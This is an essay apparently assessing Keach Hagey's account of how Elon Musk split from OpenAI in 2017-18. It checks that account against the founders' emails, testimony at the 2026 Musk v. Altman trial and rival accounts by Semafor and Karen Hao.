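Brockman and Sutskever were close to accepting. Then, on 20 September, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", signed by him and Brockman. They wrote that they wanted to work with Musk so much that they would give up shares and personal control and make themselves easy to fire. But they said they had been careless about what control would mean for the world if the company succeeded.

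They objected that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he did not want that, but the negotiation had shown them how much control mattered to him, and he might change his mind as AGI came closer. Musk had argued that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They answered that once the company was on track to AGI, it would be much more important than any individual, so presumably their resignations would not stop it. They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and thought it made no sense to build a structure that would let Musk do the same.

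This is a good argument, and the rule for adding directors makes it stronger. It requires only that nobody could overrule Musk if his intentions changed, even if they were good to begin with.

They had doubts about Altman as well. They credited him with holding firm on control when they were ready to ignore the question, and said he had been a real counterbalance to Musk. But they had not been able to fully trust his judgement because they did not understand his "cost function", meaning what he was trying to achieve. They asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him when his stated reasons kept changing, whether AGI was really his main motivation, and how it connected to his political goals. Altman testified in 2026 that he had been thinking about running for governor, which explains the question about politics better than it explains why he wanted the title.

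The email supports part of Hagey's explanation. Altman resisted Musk's terms before Brockman and Sutskever did, and AIChief's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* describes Altman and Musk competing for their colleagues' support in late August. But even if Altman had already won Brockman and Sutskever over, they did not fully trust him. They also gave a different reason for resisting Musk's terms from the one in Publishers Weekly's summary of the book. They were worried about one man controlling AGI, and said they badly wanted to work with Musk. Altman may have made the argument in the summary privately, in which case it would not appear in these emails.

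Musk answered nine minutes later, according to the timestamps OpenAI published; Hagey and her colleagues write that he answered within hours. "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw", he wrote. He said they could do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would not fund it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was a fool paying for them to create a start-up. He also said his earlier offer no longer stood. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

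### From the nonprofit to Tesla

Musk did not resign that day. According to OpenAI, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in early October that, in return for supporting the nonprofit, Musk wanted two more board seats for himself and promises from them not to quit for some time or recruit colleagues away. They never agreed. They doubted that a nonprofit could raise enough money and worried that Musk could start a competitor while they were tied to the nonprofit.

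A few weeks later Musk told them it was a happy accident that the for-profit had fallen through, since it could never have raised enough money either. He now wanted OpenAI to become part of Tesla. OpenAI says this would have given it an immediate budget of a billion dollars, which would then grow exponentially. This was the most practical way anyone had found to pay for compute. But in September, when discussing a purchase of Cerebras through Tesla, Brockman and Sutskever had pointed out that Tesla had a duty to maximise its shareholders' returns. The founders had chosen a nonprofit in 2015 to avoid this pressure.

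Tesla had also begun to compete with OpenAI for staff. Early in 2017 Musk asked OpenAI for help with Autopilot, Tesla's driving software, and Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, spent significant time on it, as did Brockman, Sutskever and Scott Gray. Musk then hired Karpathy to lead Autopilot's computer vision while still on OpenAI's board. R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* quotes his email to a Tesla vice-president: "The OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me."

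By November, OpenAI's leaders were privately considering whether to remove Musk from the board. Brockman wrote in his notes on 6 November that "the true answer is that we want him out". But he also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him, and that Sutskever felt they should try to persuade Musk to stay. According to the same notes, Altman said he would prefer to keep Musk involved and avoid a war, though he doubted it would work. Altman may still have been trying to force Musk out that autumn, but he did not tell Brockman so that day.

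### Who was paying

Musk could put pressure on OpenAI because he was its largest donor. Lopatto reports Brockman's testimony that Musk stopped his quarterly donations during the negotiations. According to Brockman's November notes, Musk complained that he had not expected to provide 70 percent of the cash, and that other people had their names on the website but had not contributed. He also predicted that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion figure.

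Musk gave about $38 million in total, the sum cited in his lawsuit. That is less than 4 percent of the $1 billion the founders announced in 2015. Altman testified that Musk had failed to fulfill a $1 billion pledge, and that Musk's donations made up only 28 percent of the nonprofit's funding from 2015 to 2020. The pledge was a joint one, though Musk had offered to cover any shortfall.

The 28 percent and the 70 percent can both be right. If $38 million was 28 percent of the total, the nonprofit raised about $136 million over the six years, and much of the rest could have come after Musk stopped giving. Altman's figure includes almost three years after Musk left, so it understates how much OpenAI depended on him in 2017. Tim Wu wrote in his New York Times review of Hagey's book that Altman turned Musk's paranoia into "enormous sums of money". That description is fair for a small laboratory,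 but $38 million would have covered less than half a percent of the hardware Sutskever had in mind.

### The resignation

In mid-January 2018, according to OpenAI, Musk congratulated the others on a successful fundraising round. He also agreed to an initial coin offering, a public sale of new digital tokens. They hoped it would raise $10 billion through a for-profit subsidiary, but Musk had changed his mind by the end of the month.

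On 31 January Musk wrote that OpenAI would lose its credibility if it went ahead with the coin offering, and that it was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". OpenAI's timeline summarises this as certain failure "unless we merged into Tesla", but Musk did not set that condition in the email. The only ways forward he could think of were a major expansion of OpenAI, a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, or perhaps both. He thought OpenAI needed far more donations and a stronger board to expand. He wrote that if things did not improve, he would reduce his involvement to almost nothing and say so publicly, because he did not want people to think he had more influence than he did.

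Musk had attached this verdict to a forwarded message headed "Top AI institutions today". In his reply, Brockman mentioned a chart of papers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The chart came from "Andrej", presumably Karpathy, who by then worked for Tesla. Brockman objected that OpenAI did not encourage its researchers to write papers and that its Dota result compared well with DeepMind's best work. He wanted to expand OpenAI and try hard to keep it a nonprofit, though he said wealthy people were much more willing to invest than to donate. He added that Altman was working on a way to raise money without a public offering.

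Musk had some reason for his pessimism. *AI Valley*, Rivlin's (2025) history of the AI industry, describes a panicky call from Altman to Reid Hoffman in 2018. "We knew why we wanted to do it. But we had no idea how", Altman said of OpenAI's work. He also told Hoffman that Musk was unhappy.

Musk said goodbye to the staff at a meeting on 20 February. According to OpenAI, he told them to pursue the path they saw to raising billions of dollars a year, and said he would work on advanced AI at Tesla, the only organisation he believed could get that much money. OpenAI gave the public a milder explanation in a blog post at the time, quoted by Benzinga, saying his departure would "eliminate a potential future conflict for Elon" as Tesla focused more on AI. OpenAI said he would continue to give advice and money.

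The conflict that the statement called "potential" and "future" already existed. Musk had hired one of OpenAI's founding researchers for Tesla and proposed that Tesla absorb the rest. The statement also left out the failed negotiations, which gave him a second reason to leave. Altman testified that Musk had lost confidence in OpenAI and did not want to be associated with something he could not control. The emails are consistent with both claims, though Altman is not a neutral judge of Musk's motives.

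Musk may have exaggerated his pessimism in January to push the others towards Tesla. But he was still pessimistic after he left, when he had much less to gain from it. On 26 December 2018 he wrote that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He said it needed billions of dollars a year immediately or it should "forget it". Less than three months later, OpenAI announced a for-profit arm with capped returns for investors.

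## Does Hagey's account hold up against the 2026 trial and rival accounts?

Musk waited almost five years after that announcement to sue. He filed first in a California state court in February 2024, dropped the case, and filed again in federal court in August. By then Microsoft had put billions of dollars into OpenAI, and Musk had started his own AI company, xAI. The delay decided the case. But the trial also tested Hagey's account, because Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had to answer questions under oath a year after she published it.

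### What Musk sued over

Musk said he had given $38 million to a charity that Altman and Brockman then turned into a business for their own profit. His two claims against them and OpenAI were breach of charitable trust (using assets given for a charitable purpose for something else) and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that it would be unfair to keep). He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. According to *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026), he wanted the defendants to hand over up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, and he wanted the court to unwind the for-profit company and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts.

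An earlier version of Musk's suit included a fraud claim, which alleged that OpenAI had duped him into donating by falsely promising to remain a nonprofit. Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the claim go forward in January 2026, saying there was "plenty of evidence" to take to a jury. Musk dropped it on 25 April, days before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. The fraud claim would have most directly raised the question of whether the founders meant what they told him.

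Musk testified to a looser promise than his slogan about stealing a charity suggests. He accepted that a nonprofit could have a for-profit arm, so long as it did not "become the main thing" (Bloomberg Tax, *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders*, 2026). He said everyone had agreed OpenAI would be a charity, and that he kept funding it for that reason. Brockman testified that he never promised Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and never saw anyone else do so. Sam Teller, Musk's former chief of staff, said he had not heard of any conditions on the donations. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, OpenAI's lawyer noted that Musk stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million in May 2017, though he kept paying the office rent until 2020. The founders all called OpenAI a nonprofit in 2015, but nobody seems to have put in writing that it had to remain one.

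### How much Musk wanted, and for how long

Hagey reported that Musk demanded majority control of the for-profit company, and the testimony confirms it. Altman said Musk first sought 90 percent of the equity, a demand that later "softened, but it was always a majority". Sutskever had admired Musk as an entrepreneur but said the push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Musk did not deny wanting control. He said that "initial control would make sense" because he was providing almost all the money, and that he would have lost it as other investors came in.

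The claim that Musk demanded 90 percent goes beyond what Hagey published and rests on Altman's memory. In a September 2017 message, Zilis put Musk's demand at 50 to 60 percent, so if Altman remembers correctly, Musk probably asked for 90 percent earlier.

The witnesses disagreed about whether Musk would have given up control. Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman's testimony fits the board rules Musk proposed that September, which would have let his own appointees keep him in control. If Musk was sincere, he would have given up little by making a binding commitment, and it might have saved the deal.

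Altman also testified that his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died. In Bloomberg Government's version, Musk answered that he hadn't "thought about it a ton" but that maybe he should pass it to his children. Altman called this "hair-raising". The exchange adds a detail to Hagey's account, though other reporters in the courtroom recorded slightly different words, and Altman had an obvious interest in telling the story. Musk's answer sounds offhand in every version, so it is decent evidence that he had not thought much about who would control AGI after him, but poor evidence that he planned to keep control in his family.

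Altman also objected to Musk's proposed split of the shares, which he felt undervalued the other founders' work. He said he wanted to "stand up for Greg and Ilya". So the fight was partly about equity and partly about the worry that one man would control AGI.

### Who went back on the deal?

Musk said the split happened because he stopped trusting the others. He said they had reached a consensus on how to structure the company and then abandoned it, and that they "were frankly not being entirely honest with me". He decided that they really wanted as much of the company as possible for themselves.

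Hagey's account partly supports Musk. If Altman won over Brockman and Sutskever, Musk could reasonably feel that people he had been counting on had changed sides. His description of the 2017 negotiations as "brainstorming" is much harder to believe, because he admitted in the same testimony that he had told a representative to file the paperwork for a for-profit company.

The trial also produced new evidence about how Altman won Brockman over. In August 2017 Birchall, Musk's wealth manager, told Musk that Altman had given Brockman a deal worth $10 million. "Naturally, Greg is going to have greater allegiance toward Sam", Birchall wrote. Brockman denied concealing the deal and said he had disclosed it when Musk asked, though he accepted that Musk had not known about it. Birchall was only guessing at the effect on Brockman's loyalty. Still, Brockman had a financial tie to Altman, so Altman's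 persuasiveness, which is Hagey's explanation, may not be the only reason Brockman sided with him.

Brockman wrote in his private journal, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon", in an entry that KTVU dates to August 2017. In the same passage he wrote about the prospect of making $1 billion. If the date is right, Brockman was thinking about escaping from Musk weeks before he and Sutskever told Musk how much they wanted to work with him. Musk's lawyers presented the entry as proof of greed and pointed out that Brockman's stake is now worth about $30 billion. Brockman answered that he had wanted fair compensation and that the nonprofit's money did not pay for anyone's stake. The entry shows that he was thinking about the money, but not how much it mattered to him.

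Sutskever had doubts even earlier, in November 2015, before OpenAI launched. He texted that the work would probably become very stressful and that, with Musk "bankrolling", it would be "hard to stop". Brockman testified that Musk did not know AI and had not spent the time to get good at it. He said that when an employee showed Musk an early chat program, Musk called it stupid. Altman may well have persuaded both men, as Hagey says, but both already had reasons to agree with him.

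The testimony about Musk's departure adds a disagreement over safety. Josh Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, recalled challenging Musk at the farewell meeting in February 2018. Musk wanted to build AGI very fast because he feared that someone else would get it and misuse it. Achiam thought racing was "unsafe and reckless", and Musk called him a jackass. Dario Amodei later gave Achiam a golden jackass trophy, inscribed with a message never to stop being a jackass for safety. Brockman remembered Musk saying that there was no point in the sheep dictating safety if the wolves did not. Both witnesses hold large stakes in OpenAI, Achiam's worth more than $50 million. But the attitude they describe is consistent with Musk's emails about DeepMind, and it makes it hard to see him as the cautious founder whom the others pushed out.

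### What the jury decided

On 18 May 2026 nine jurors took less than two hours to agree unanimously that Musk had sued too late. According to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026), they needed to answer only two of the form's eight questions. Exlitem's *Jury rejects tech trust lawsuit over time limits* reports that they marked the charitable-trust and unjust-enrichment claims as barred by the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing, and skipped the questions about fault. MLex therefore overstates the verdict when it says the defendants "did not breach" the charitable trust. The claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on the charitable-trust claim.

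Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He filed on 5 August 2024, so the cut-off dates were 5 August 2021 and 5 August 2022, as Local News Matters explains. Musk therefore had to argue that the wrong came after those dates. He testified that neither Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 nor its $2 billion investment in 2021 was a breach, and that the "looting" came with the Microsoft deal of 2023. He said that suspecting someone might steal your car is different from having it stolen. OpenAI's lawyers replied that any trust had ended by September 2020, when his contributions stopped.

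The jurors therefore never decided whether the founders had made Musk a binding promise in 2015, or whether Altman and Brockman broke one, so the verdict supports neither side's version of 2017. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors also did not reach OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire its staff for a rival.

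The jury was also only advisory, so the judge could have disagreed with it. She accepted its finding at once, said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, and dismissed the claims. Musk called the decision a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Despite its headline, The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports only that he announced he would appeal, and the coverage from May records no filing.

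The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The unusual procedure may give Musk an opening. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, so Musk would presumably have to attack the judge's own reasoning. According to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, the appeal court is likely to stick to a narrow legal question, perhaps when a reasonable person in Musk's position should have realised that OpenAI had changed. Even if Musk won on that point, he would still have to prove that there was a promise and that the others broke it.

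### Semafor's earlier date

Before Hagey's book, the best-known account of the split was Reed Albergotti's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI*, which the news site Semafor published in March 2023. Albergotti reported that Musk told Altman in early 2018 that OpenAI had fallen fatally behind Google. Musk offered to take control and run it himself. The other founders refused, and he left without giving most of the money he had promised.

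Hagey puts Musk's bid for control in 2017, and the emails and testimony show that she is right. The sources for Albergotti's Semafor article may have merged that bid with a later episode. In January 2018, Musk told the others that OpenAI was failing, and his plan to move it into Tesla would also have put him in charge. So Albergotti was right that Musk wanted control in early 2018 but missed the bigger fight a few months before.

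The date matters because it changes Musk's apparent motive. In Semafor's order of events, Musk thinks OpenAI is losing to Google and offers to rescue it. In Hagey's, he declares it hopeless after he has already failed to get control, so his pessimism looks more like a reaction to that failure. The documents support her order, but they do not show that his pessimism was insincere. Brockman, who had no reason to help Musk, testified that Musk left because he felt OpenAI could not compete with Google.

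Semafor also put Musk's contributions at $100 million, a figure Musk himself used in 2023. When OpenAI's lawyer confronted him with it at the trial, he said he had been mistaken and the true sum was $38 million.

### Karen Hao's version

Karen Hao, a journalist who has covered OpenAI since 2019, published *Empire of AI* in the same week of May 2025 as Hagey's book. Altman and OpenAI declined to cooperate with her, so she relied on documents and on interviews with many current and former employees. Her sequence of events is close to Hagey's. Brockman and Sutskever first favoured Musk as chief executive. Altman then suggested to Brockman that it could be dangerous to put someone so famous and unpredictable in charge of such a powerful technology. Brockman changed his mind and persuaded Sutskever to do the same.

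Hagey and Hao had very different access but agree on Altman's part, so it probably happened roughly as they describe. In Publishers Weekly's summary of Hagey, Altman says Musk would be too difficult to work with. In Hao's version, Altman used Musk's temperament as the reason to worry about his control, which helps connect that summary to the September 2017 email about one man controlling AGI.

Hagey and Hao differ more over motives. Hagey treats Altman's fear of AI as a belief he picked up from Thiel and the people around Yudkowsky. Hao argues that Altman echoed Musk's language about AI danger in 2015 to recruit him, and she sees talk of saving humanity as one way AI companies justify gathering power. The timing does not settle this, because Altman's essays and his weekly dinners with Musk both date from early 2015. He could have believed what he wrote and also known that it would appeal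 to Musk.

### A biography with Altman at its centre

The most serious objection to the book is Altman's complaint about attributing a company's history to one person, and some of the reviews suggest it has merit. When Publishers Weekly and Wu discuss Musk, they describe Altman as acting and the others as responding. The trial evidence indicates that responsibility was more widely shared. Brockman and Sutskever had their own reasons to resist Musk, and Musk's terms were very hard to accept, so the split could have happened even with someone less persuasive in Altman's place.

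Even if Hagey's book gives Altman too much importance, it does not seem to flatter him. The Journal published an excerpt in March 2025 about the board's decision to fire him in November 2023. In it, she describes Sutskever and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, collecting examples of his alleged lies. Sutskever confirmed at the trial that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", though he later backed Altman's return. That testimony supports some of the least flattering reporting in the book.

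According to Publishers Weekly, Altman mostly equivocated about OpenAI's change to a for-profit company, the question that mattered most to Musk's lawsuit. If so, Hagey's access to him told her little about it. She could check Altman's version against other people's, but she apparently could not ask Musk, so Musk's testimony is the most useful thing to read alongside her account of the negotiations.
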